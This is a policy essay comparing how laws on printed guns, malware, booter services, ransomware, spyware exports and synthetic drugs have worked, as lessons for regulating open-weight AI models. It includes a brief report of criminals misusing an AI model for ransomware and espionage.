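American police reported roughly 1,600 privately made firearms recovered in crimes to federal authorities in 2017, and close to 27,500 in 2023, according to a 2025 US Justice Department report. The report also found that criminals were increasingly using printed guns but, as ABC News notes, did not specify how many of the 27,500 were printed. Police say the gun used to kill the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York in 2024 was probably printed.

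Part of the increase reflects better reporting. Local police decide which guns to submit for tracing, and many had little reason to submit one without a serial number until the ATF encouraged it. The count also leaves out every home-made gun that police never found. The count is good evidence that ghost guns became a common problem for American police, but it does not show how many there were or how fast their number grew.

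Growth slowed around the time of the kit rule. The Supreme Court's opinion in *VanDerStok* puts the count at more than 19,000 for 2021, about 12 times the 2017 number. Over the next two years the count rose by about 45%. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about 65,000 in 2023.

The rule took effect only in August 2022 and is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Growth from a very small base nearly always slows, and the early figures rose partly because police were learning to report these guns. Several states had also passed their own restrictions, and cities were suing kit sellers. Some guns recovered in 2023 may have come from kits bought before the rule. A better test would compare states that already had strict kit laws with states where the federal rule changed more, and would count printed guns separately to see whether people had switched from kits to printing.

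In the early years, printed guns had little visible effect on crime despite the failure to contain the files. In 2018 Brockmann wrote in his SIPRI commentary that nobody had seen printed guns transform the illegal gun market, terrorism or assassinations. He gave mostly practical reasons. The Liberator could fire only a few shots before its parts needed replacing, and it was unreliable and unsafe. Good printers were expensive. Criminals could also buy conventional guns on the black market, and many of those were just as hard to trace.

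These reasons have little to do with the legal orders against Defense Distributed, and most are temporary. Some printers now cost only a few hundred dollars, and hobbyists have published better designs. Regulators who looked only at the first five years might have concluded that open distribution was harmless. They could make the same mistake with early open-weight AI models, because they can learn little about a stronger model's effects from a published one that is too weak to do much damage.

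### Controlling ammunition and possession

Japan, the United Kingdom and Germany regulate guns at more points than the United States does. All three require a licence or permit for most guns and ammunition, and punish unlicensed possession even if the owner has never used the gun. British and German law also controls important gun parts such as barrels. Someone who prints a gun in these countries therefore commits a crime by having it, and must still get ammunition. US federal law doesn't require a background check to buy ammunition or a barrel.

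Possession laws have let police act before anyone was hurt. In 2014, Japanese police arrested Yoshitomo Imura, a college employee who had shown his printed guns in online videos. They found several guns but no ammunition, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison. In 2017, police searching the London home of a student, Tendai Muswere, for drugs found parts of a printed gun. He received a three-year sentence in 2019.

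Both arrests came about partly through luck or carelessness. Imura advertised what he had made, and officers entered Muswere's home looking for something else. But once police found the guns, prosecutors did not have to prove that either man planned to shoot anyone. A similar law against possessing dangerous AI models would be harder to enforce, because a model is a file that its owner can encrypt or copy abroad, and officers who found it would have to establish what it could do.

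Strict laws have not prevented every attack. On 9 October 2019 a gunman tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, during Yom Kippur. He had made several of his weapons himself, some of them with printed parts. The locked door kept him out and his guns jammed repeatedly, but he killed two people nearby. German law may be part of the reason his weapons were poor, and so may have saved lives. But he had also written that he wanted to prove home-made weapons could work, so he might have built them even if he could have bought better ones.

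The assassination of Shinzo Abe, Japan's former prime minister, in July 2022 is stronger evidence of the limits of ammunition control. The killer's gun was home-made but not printed, and he had made his own gunpowder. A patient person with a single target needs very little ammunition, while criminal gangs need a regular supply, which gives police more chances to notice them.

Designers have also tried to avoid using the parts that governments control. In 2020 a gunmaker in Germany published a design for a printable weapon, meant for people in countries where ordinary gun parts are hard to get, and police in several European countries have since seized copies. Controls on barrels and similar parts will therefore probably become less effective as designs improve. Ammunition is harder to make at home, because it takes different skills and dangerous materials that a plastic printer cannot supply.

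It is difficult to say how much of the lower rate of gun violence in these countries is due to ammunition controls. The countries had few guns and little gun crime long before 3D printers existed, and they restricted possession and ammunition together, so a comparison with the United States cannot separate the effects of the two restrictions. The individual cases suggest that scarce ammunition hinders ordinary criminals substantially and a determined assassin much less. They also suggest that it matters more than any restriction on the files, which people in all these countries can find online.

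Shooters use up their ammunition and have to get more, which exposes them to the law each time. Cheap AI has no obvious equivalent when the harm takes place entirely in software, because someone who has trained or downloaded a model can run it repeatedly with only a computer and electricity. The comparison is closer for physical attacks, which still require materials from a supplier.

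## Has criminal law reduced the making and use of malware?

Malware is software written to damage computers, take control of them or steal from them. It resembles cheaply trained AI more closely than a printed gun does, because its users need nothing like ammunition. In the 1980s, governments began to outlaw breaking into computers, and many later banned making or supplying the tools for it. Police operations against one kind of attack have reduced it for weeks or months at a time. Evidence that the bans on tools have reduced malware is much harder to find.

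### Separating criminals from security testers

The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. The UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 contains a similar offence. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. The choice of tool makes no difference to this offence, so someone who guesses a password is as guilty as someone who writes a program to steal it.

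Companies hire security testers to break into their systems and find flaws. Independent researchers often look for the same flaws without permission, and for years they worried that American law made it a crime merely to break a website's terms of use. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that a police officer who searched a database in return for money had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use it. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge researchers who act in good faith.

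Security testers and criminals use many of the same programs, so laws against these tools have to distinguish between the two groups. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, signed in Budapest in 2001, does so mainly by intent. Article 6 requires governments to punish people who make, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, if they intend someone to use it to commit such an offence. It exempts authorised testing, and governments may opt out of most of the article. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026.

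British law goes further. Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* also makes it a crime to supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" for a computer offence, even if the supplier does not want it used that way. The maximum sentence is two years.

Suppose a tester writes a program that finds weak passwords and posts it on a public website so that companies can check their own systems, knowing that thieves could use it too. The Crown Prosecution Service advises that suspicion of misuse is not enough to convict her. It tells prosecutors to ask whether she built the program solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels and whether many people use it lawfully. They should also ask whether she gave it to vetted security professionals or to anyone who wanted it.

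These questions are hardest to answer on the day she publishes, when the program has no users of either kind. The Act also does not define "likely". The CyberUp Campaign, which wants Parliament to reform the Act, objected to this uncertainty in *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* (2020).

Germany had a similar dispute after adding section 202c to its criminal code in 2007. The section punishes people who prepare a computer crime by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. Researchers objected that the same program can have both lawful and criminal uses, and several took their tools offline or moved their projects abroad. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the section covers only programs that someone developed or altered with illegal use in mind, so a program isn't covered merely because a criminal could use it.

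Under the German or Budapest test, the publisher of a general-purpose AI model would almost never be guilty, since few developers build such a model primarily for crime. The British test, which depends on whether criminal use is "likely", is less clear. If a million people download a capable model, some will almost certainly misuse it, but any particular person probably will not. A court would have to decide whether "likely" refers to misuse by anyone or by a particular person.

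### A global treaty that is not yet in force

Russia and China never joined the Budapest Convention. Russia pressed instead for a treaty at the United Nations, and the General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. Countries can sign it until the end of 2026, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) counts 96 signatories in early December, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia but not the United States.

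The treaty will take effect only after 40 countries have ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* lists three so far, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three attached reservations, and Azerbaijan's would limit criminal liability for most offences involving hacking tools to cases of serious harm. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia planned to submit the treaty to its parliament by the end of the year, also with reservations.

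Some governments already want to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention. In *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, Anjum and Abdalla (2026) describe a Chinese proposal to make advertising, technical support and payment companies liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services. This would be an international version of the gatekeeper duty that Kraakman analysed. Russia's draft would cover the criminal use of AI, along with "extremism" and offences involving historical content. The European Union and the United Kingdom want evidence of a gap in existing law before anything is added. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention already applies to crimes committed with AI, because its offences do not depend on the technology used. The UN will discuss the proposals in January 2027.

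### Police action against attacks for hire

The best measurements of enforcement concern denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with so much traffic that nobody can use it. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, to people without the skill to carry them out. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam.

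*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied police action against this market. One common kind of attack bounces traffic off badly configured servers. The researchers used records from decoys that had posed as such servers since 2014 and logged each victim. They also collected the running totals of attacks that most booters display on their websites to attract customers. They then used the long-term trend and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, and looked for periods with far fewer.

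*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods to study a larger police operation. In December 2022 American, British and Dutch police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then working. They seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. Vu and colleagues compared four separate counts of attacks, including alerts from the network security company NETSCOUT. They also hosted the warning page to which police redirected the seized addresses, so they could see how many people still tried to visit.

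| Event | Estimated fall in attacks | How long it lasted | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter market (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing of a man involved in the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
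| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai malware, and other events (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 15 addresses and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of 49 addresses (December 2022) | 20–40% | about 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
| Seizure of 13 addresses (May 2023) | no clear effect | – | Vu and colleagues |

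Collier and colleagues first found drops in attacks in the data, then matched them to events in the news. There were so many arrests and court cases that some matches could be coincidence. Attacks fell sharply after the Mirai sentencing, but other events may have disrupted the market in the same weeks, so they concluded that court cases had no consistent effect. Differences between countries strengthen the evidence that the takedowns had an effect. After Webstresser was seized, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but not significantly in Russia. In the Netherlands they more than doubled, probably because customers were taking revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

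In a separate study of the December 2018 operation, *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction.

The 2022 figures probably overstate how much the police takedown reduced attacks. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, and two of the four counts showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the fall as an upper limit on the takedown's effect. In NETSCOUT's data, attacks of the type that booters favour fell from about 100,000 a week to 70,000.

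Twenty-five of the 48 booters seized in December 2022 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most changed only the ending of their web address. All 11 seized in May 2023 also returned. But the new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, and some owners left the business. One tried to sell his source code in March 2023, and by May someone was using a booter's chat channel to look for freelance programming work.

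The number of attacks nevertheless recovered, while visits to the seized booters stayed low. New sellers probably took over their customers. The two largest booters, which by their own figures carried out more than half of all attacks, had also survived both rounds of seizures.

### Ransomware

Booters make little money compared with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. Many ransomware groups also steal the files and threaten to publish them. LockBit rented its ransomware to other criminals, known as affiliates, who carried out the attacks and gave LockBit a share of the ransom.

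In February 2024 an international operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) took over LockBit's website and servers. The group was back within a week, as Vu and colleagues note. The NCA reported in May that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%. This was a large effect on one group, but its affiliates can switch to rivals, so ransomware may not have fallen overall.

The police also found data that victims had paid LockBit to delete. Publicising this may have done LockBit more lasting damage than seizing its servers, because companies have less reason to pay for deletion when criminals are known to keep the data anyway.

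Victims have become less willing to pay. According to figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, ransom payments fell by about 8% in 2025, to roughly $820 million, while the number of attacks that ransomware groups claimed rose by about 50% (The Defiant, *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*). Criminals therefore collected almost 40% less per claimed attack than in 2024. *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks* adds that victims paid only 28% of ransoms, the lowest share yet.

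The fall in total payments may disappear as the data are revised. Chainalysis raised its 2024 total from about $814 million to $892 million as it identified more of the criminals' accounts, and a revision of the same size would erase the 2025 decline. The rise in attacks is also doubtful, because the count relies on victims that groups name in public, usually to punish them for not paying. If fewer victims pay, the count grows even when the number of attacks does not.

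Police action is also only one possible reason for the lower payment rate. Chainalysis credits better responses by victims. A company with recent backups can restore its files without buying the key, and it would have done so whether or not police had acted against LockBit. The figures cannot separate these causes, but they do show that victims can make a crime less profitable without anyone identifying the criminal.

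### Why arrests are rare and pressure on services works better

Many ransomware operators live in countries that will not extradite them. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, with running LockBit, but Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. In Becker's model, a longer sentence adds almost nothing to the expected punishment if the chance of conviction is close to zero. The UN treaty would not change this even if Russia ratified it.

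The customers of booters are much easier to find. Only about 2% of visits to the seized addresses came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's location, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Police mostly warn these customers because they believe many are minors. The drawback of arresting sellers is that their competitors gain the business.

Most young offenders cannot pay for the damage they cause. An American court ordered one of the men behind Mirai, who was in his early twenties, to pay $8.6 million for attacks on Rutgers University. Adam Mudd, a British teenager, ran a booter that customers used for 1.7 million attacks. He received 21 months in custody, and a court ordered him to repay about £70,000.

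Mirai also shows how a law against tools can backfire. The program hijacked large numbers of devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. In September 2016, three weeks after police arrested the alleged owners of vDOS, Mirai's author posted its source code on HackForums. Collier and colleagues write that the author apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy, since anyone might have downloaded the code once it was public. The following month, an attack using Mirai cut off access to Twitter, Netflix and many other sites. Someone who illegally possesses a dangerous AI model would have the same reason to publish it.

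Services are harder to replace than code. Of the 49 addresses seized in December 2022, 40 had been bought through one American company, Namecheap, so police needed the help of very few businesses. But sellers adapted, and the share of seized addresses registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first round to 69% in the second.

Payment companies had similar power over the market. Collier and colleagues cite research on vDOS, a booter that reportedly earned over $600,000 in two years. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably remained profitable until the arrests.

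Some of the longest-lasting effects came from cheap measures. HackForums closed its booter market after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent, and the number of attacks stayed down for 13 weeks. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements telling British users who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing for about as long as the advertisements ran, while the number on American targets rose faster than before. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

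Collier and colleagues think the advertisements worked because many young customers believed that booters were more or less legal. A warning can correct that belief, but it would do little to deter a ransomware gang whose members know they are committing a crime.

### What AI had changed by 2026

Booters exist because most of their customers cannot carry out an attack themselves. AI can now supply some of the skill they lack. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal who seemed unable to write working malware without help had used its model Claude to build ransomware, and was selling it for $400 to $1,200. Another criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

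That November, Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80–90% of the work, but only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already warned that AI would further shorten the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attacks that exploit it, leaving defenders less time to install a fix.

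Anthropic's reports necessarily leave out criminals who run an open-weight model on their own machines, and they may well be the more careful ones.

Vu and colleagues would consider it a significant success if police reduced denial-of-service attacks from a mass market to a problem of skilled individuals. Cheap AI could undo that success by making the skill common. Attackers would still need enough connected machines to flood a target, and extortionists would still have to collect and spend the money, so pressure on hosting and payment companies could remain partly effective. That pressure would do much less to stop someone who only wants to destroy data.

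## Have export controls and sanctions on hacking tools worked?

Some hacking tools come from registered companies that sell to governments, rather than from criminals hiding from the police. States have tried to restrain these companies with export controls and with sanctions, which cut named firms and people off from customers and suppliers. These measures have badly hurt at least one large company, but they have done very little to limit code that anyone can copy, as the United States found when it tried to control encryption in the 1990s.

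### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, under the same export rules it later applied to Cody Wilson's gun files. US intelligence agencies wanted foreigners to keep using codes the agencies could break.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and users soon copied it abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years over the export of a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, by which time people all over the world had PGP. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published the source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them back into a working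 program.

Companies that sold software had to be more careful. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave American customers 128-bit keys and most foreign customers 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days by trying possible keys on borrowed computers. The controls left ordinary foreign users with weak security for years, while anyone with a strong reason to hide something could download PGP.

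Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, but the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995. In May 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled two to one in *Bernstein v. United States* that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it. The ruling is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, because the court withdrew the opinion a few months later so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

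Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could export most encryption products of any strength after a single government review, and anyone could post open-source encryption code online after notifying the government by email. The lawsuit was one reason for the change. Another was that American companies had complained for years about losing sales to foreign rivals who offered strong encryption. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers fall back on the weak encryption that the old rules had required for exports, because programmers had never removed it.

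### The 2013 rule on intrusion software

The next attempt targeted software for breaking into devices. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export they will control. The lists are not legally binding, but members normally write them into national law. In 2013, after reports that Western firms had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, the members added an entry on "intrusion software".

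The entry defined this as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or alter data, or change how a program normally runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

Members controlled the products used to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. The intended target was a spyware company's control panel. They did not control the intrusion software itself, so a traveller with an infected phone did not need an export licence. They also controlled the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software, and this control caused most of the trouble.

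In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export these items to any country except Canada. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's router and writes a short program to prove an attacker could use it. To help the company fix the flaw, she has to explain how the program works, which could have counted as exporting knowledge for developing intrusion software. She might also have needed a licence to explain it to a foreign colleague in her own office, because American law treats that as an export too. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

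Criminals would not have applied for export licenses, so the requirement would have mainly delayed the people repairing flaws. The department withdrew the draft after more than 200 mostly critical comments, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge that people share to report or fix a vulnerability, or to respond to an attack. They also narrowed the export control on products that "operate" intrusion software to cover only those that command and control it.

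The American version took effect in March 2022. It lets companies export most of these items to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries such as Iran. It is stricter for government customers in countries including China and Russia. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product on a system without the owner's permission. Like the computer-misuse laws on supplying tools, this condition depends on what the seller knows about the buyer.

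The United States took more than eight years to turn the Wassenaar entry into a working rule, mostly because the first definition covered defenders' work as well as attackers'. Even the final version leaves out published code, since Wassenaar's dual-use list exempts software in the public domain. The free edition of Metasploit, a popular toolkit for breaking into computers, therefore needs no licence. Extending the rule to such code would not have helped much, because controls on files that people send or share online are "inherently difficult" to enforce, as SIPRI said in the case of 3D-printed guns. An open-weight AI model would be just as hard to keep within a country's borders.

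### Blacklisting the spyware companies

From 2021 the United States relied more on naming particular companies. The best known is NSO Group, an Israeli firm founded in 2010 that makes Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone. Researchers say it can also turn the phone into a recording device, and have found it on the phones of journalists, activists and people close to the murdered Saudi columnist Jamal Khashoggi, according to Michigan Public (2026).

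In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and a smaller Israeli rival, Candiru, on its Entity List, which bars Americans from exporting controlled items to listed foreign organisations without a licence. The department said NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists, officials and others, according to IAPP's *U.S. Commerce Department blacklists NSO Group amid phone hacking allegations*. Officials would review licence applications with a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). A listed company can therefore lose access to American software and cloud services that its competitors can still buy.

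NSO's business suffered after the listing. In August 2022 it cut about 100 of its roughly 700 jobs, and talks to sell its technology to the American defence contractor L3Harris collapsed after the White House objected. *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* describes a severe financial decline. Lee is a critic of the company, but its own leaders agree that the restrictions did damage. The listing was not the only cause, because NSO also lost many possible customers late in 2021, when Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37.

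NSO has spent heavily to get off the list, including at least $7.6 million on American lobbying between 2020 and 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump*). In late 2025 a group led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds bought the company, and David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, became its chairman (Kabri, *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group*). On his first day, Friedman promised to seek NSO's removal from the list, which he called political (Kahana, 2025, *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president*). NSO was still on the list in June 2026.

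In March 2023 the Biden administration also barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a significant risk to national security. That July it put four companies from Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, on the Entity List. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian, one of his associates and five companies, freezing any American assets they held and barring Americans from dealing with them. The State Department also began to refuse visas to people involved in the misuse or sale of spyware and to their close relatives. By the time the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published its 2024 survey of the industry, *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, the department had applied this policy to 13 people but had not published their names.

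Such measures last only as long as governments choose to keep them. On 30 December 2025 the US Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, including one whom investigators had identified as a top executive. The Office of Senator Bennet's *Letter to Bessent and Rubio re commercial spyware sanctions delistings* (2026) complains that the department gave Congress no explanation.

European governments have licensing powers but have used them unevenly. EU law requires a licence to export listed surveillance tools, and each member state decides on its own companies' applications. Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware firm, in 2016. A European Parliament committee found that Greece had facilitated the export of Predator spyware, which a militia in Sudan then abused.

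The United Kingdom and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on principles for the whole trade in hacking tools. It has produced a voluntary code of practice for states, but neither Israel nor India, which host many of the vendors, joined its first declaration.

### WhatsApp against NSO

A private company has imposed some of the clearest limits on NSO. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO in October 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 users with Pegasus. NSO claimed the legal immunity of the foreign governments it worked for, but that claim failed in 2023 when the US Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and Californian hacking laws, leaving a jury to decide only the damages.

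In May 2025 the jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and about $167.3 million in punitive damages against NSO, a ratio of about 376 to one. American courts rarely allow a ratio above nine to one, and in October Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to that level. The final judgment, including compensation for the losses, was $4,447,190 (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025). NSO had acknowledged at trial that it spent tens of millions of dollars a year on ways to get into phones, so damages of this size are a modest business expense.

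Hamilton's permanent injunction was a greater threat to NSO. Unless WhatsApp consents, NSO may not create accounts on the service, write software that interacts with it or collect its data (Bloomberg Law's *NSO Group Set to Be Blocked From WhatsApp Over Phone Hacking* (2025)). NSO told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*), though it had reason to exaggerate because it was trying to avoid the order. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal. The appeal was still pending in May 2026, when the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other groups asked the appeals court to uphold the injunction (CPJ 2026).

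In June 2026 Meta accused NSO of breaking the injunction by sending malicious links to WhatsApp users. Meta had found fewer than ten targets, mainly in Jordan and Lebanon (Jungco 2026, in *Meta*). That is far fewer than the 1,400 targeted in 2019, but Meta can count only the attacks it detects, and a company under a court order has a strong reason to hide its attacks better.

A court order against a spyware maker is hard to enforce when proving a violation would reveal how to avoid detection. In October, Hamilton declined to hold NSO in contempt. Meta's case depended on one investigator, who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO by their technical traits (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). The judge found the evidence too thin, and Meta would not reveal exactly how he had linked them because spyware makers could use the details to evade detection.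 Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar concern.

Individual victims have had less success than Meta. In September 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a suit against NSO by journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*). The journalists plan to appeal. British law now also lets victims sue the spyware maker's customer. Pundyk (2026) reports in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States* that Bahrain cannot claim immunity from a suit by exiled dissidents over spyware used on them in the United Kingdom.

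### Did the trade shrink or move?

Nobody outside the industry knows how much spyware it sells. The best public evidence is the Atlantic Council's map of the market. The first version covered 435 companies and people in 42 countries from 1992 to 2023. Of these, 49 were vendors, and the rest were investors, suppliers, subsidiaries, holding companies, partners and individuals.

A company counted as a vendor if it advertised spyware, if journalists or researchers had described it as selling spyware, or if leaks or court records showed that it had such products. Every entry needed two public sources. The list excluded surveillance hardware and phone-monitoring apps that a jealous spouse might install by hand. This method favours companies already exposed and probably misses the most discreet ones.

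*Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extended the map to 2024 and counted 561 entries in 46 countries. Most of the 130 additions were older companies and people that the researchers had just discovered, and only 43 dated from 2024. The researchers also assumed that an existing company was still active in 2024 unless they found evidence that it had closed. The map therefore cannot show whether sales rose or fell after the blacklisting.

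Other evidence suggests the trade remained busy. Google attributed half of the previously unknown software flaws it caught attackers using in 2023 to spyware vendors, two years after the United States blacklisted NSO.

Some companies changed their names to hide their identities. Candiru did so four times in nine years and is now Saito Tech. The Indian firm Appin, which allegedly hacked people for paying clients, became Sunkissed Organic Farms. But only seven of the 49 vendors (about 14%) had changed their names, and Candiru had made most of its changes before the United States listed it. Companies were trying to avoid bad publicity long before they faced sanctions. A new name also doesn't always hide a company. In September 2026, three American lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to list Sunkissed Organic Farms and two other Indian firms (SC Media's *US lawmakers ask government to ban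 3 hack-for-hire firms* (2026)).

Other vendors spread their business across borders. The Israeli vendor Quadream set up a company in Cyprus to promote its products in the EU, and Intellexa also used Cyprus as a base for reaching European customers. But Graham and colleagues found the industry still concentrated in Israel, India and Italy in 2024. That pattern should have changed if controls had driven out many vendors.

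The number of US investors shown on the map rose from 11 to 31 in a year, despite US restrictions on the industry, though this count doesn't measure how much they invested. In early 2025 an American firm, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru, which is on the Entity List. It could do so because the list restricts American exports to a company but not American investment in it, a gap that Congress or the Treasury could close.

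### Companies and code

The best objection to these controls is that the industry adapted. Vendors changed their names, found new investors and reached customers by new routes, and governments that wanted spyware could still buy it. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* brief on middlemen describes several purchases made through resellers. In 2018, for example, Bangladesh bought Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand, although it does not allow direct trade with Israel.

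Defenders of the controls reply that adapting to them costs money. People in the trade told the brief's researchers that each broker adds 10–15% to the price of an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Three brokers in a row would raise the price by 33–52%, which would put some tools out of reach of smaller agencies, though a rich government would still pay. This evidence is anecdotal. Brokers were also working well before 2021, so the controls caused only part of the added cost. Stronger evidence for the defenders is that NSO lost staff, a buyer and access to suppliers.

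Controls could do this to NSO because it has employees, customers and bank accounts. They can't restrain leaked code in the same way. In July 2015 someone broke into Hacking Team and published its internal files, including exploits, and criminals were using some of the exploits within days. The Italian government revoked the company's export licence the following year, and the company later changed its owner and name, but no licence applied to the people who had downloaded the files.

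Spyware companies also depend on their staff in a way that the owner of an AI model does not. Apple and Google keep fixing the flaws that spyware exploits, so vendors have to keep paying people to find new ones. A leaked exploit loses much of its value once phones are updated, but a copied AI model keeps working. If cheap AI became good at finding flaws, spyware makers would need fewer of the employees and suppliers through whom governments can now pressure them.

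## Did banning drugs by their effects stop new synthetic drugs?

The Wassenaar members struggled to define hacking software by what it does, and legislators have faced a similar problem with synthetic drugs. Most drug laws name the molecules they ban, so a chemist can get around them by changing a molecule slightly. The new version may affect the brain in much the same way, but it is legal to sell until the government adds it to the list.

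Officials call new synthetic drugs "new psychoactive substances", and British shops sold them as "legal highs". Many imitate cannabis, cocaine or heroin. The European Union's drugs agency now monitors 1,050 new psychoactive substances and reports that European countries still detect about one more a week (EUDA, 2026).

Ireland in 2010 and the UK in 2016 tried to stop new synthetic drugs by banning any substance with a psychoactive effect, whatever its chemical structure. Nearly all the shops selling these drugs closed, and casual use fell. But chemists kept inventing new drugs, and use in British prisons stayed high or rose. China, where many of these drugs are made, has since banned whole chemical families, which probably did more than the UK's ban to change which drugs people in Britain took.

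### Four ways to define an illegal drug

| Design | Legal test | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | The law names the substance | UK Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 | A chemist can alter the molecule |
| Chemical family | The molecule has a core structure that the law describes | China's fentanyl controls (2019) | A chemist can start from a different core |
| Similarity | The substance closely resembles a banned drug | US Analogue Act (1986) | Experts can disagree about what counts as similar |
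| Effect | The substance can alter how a person thinks or feels | UK Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 | Legislators must exempt ordinary products, and prosecutors must prove the effect |

A list of banned drugs is the easiest kind of law to apply, because a laboratory identifies the substance and the court checks whether the law names it. But officials need time to gather evidence of harm before they add a drug. In New Zealand, classifying a drug could take up to two years after experts recommended it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018). New Zealand and the UK both introduced faster, temporary bans in 2011. New Zealand used them on 22 compounds in two years, but officials still had to identify each compound first.

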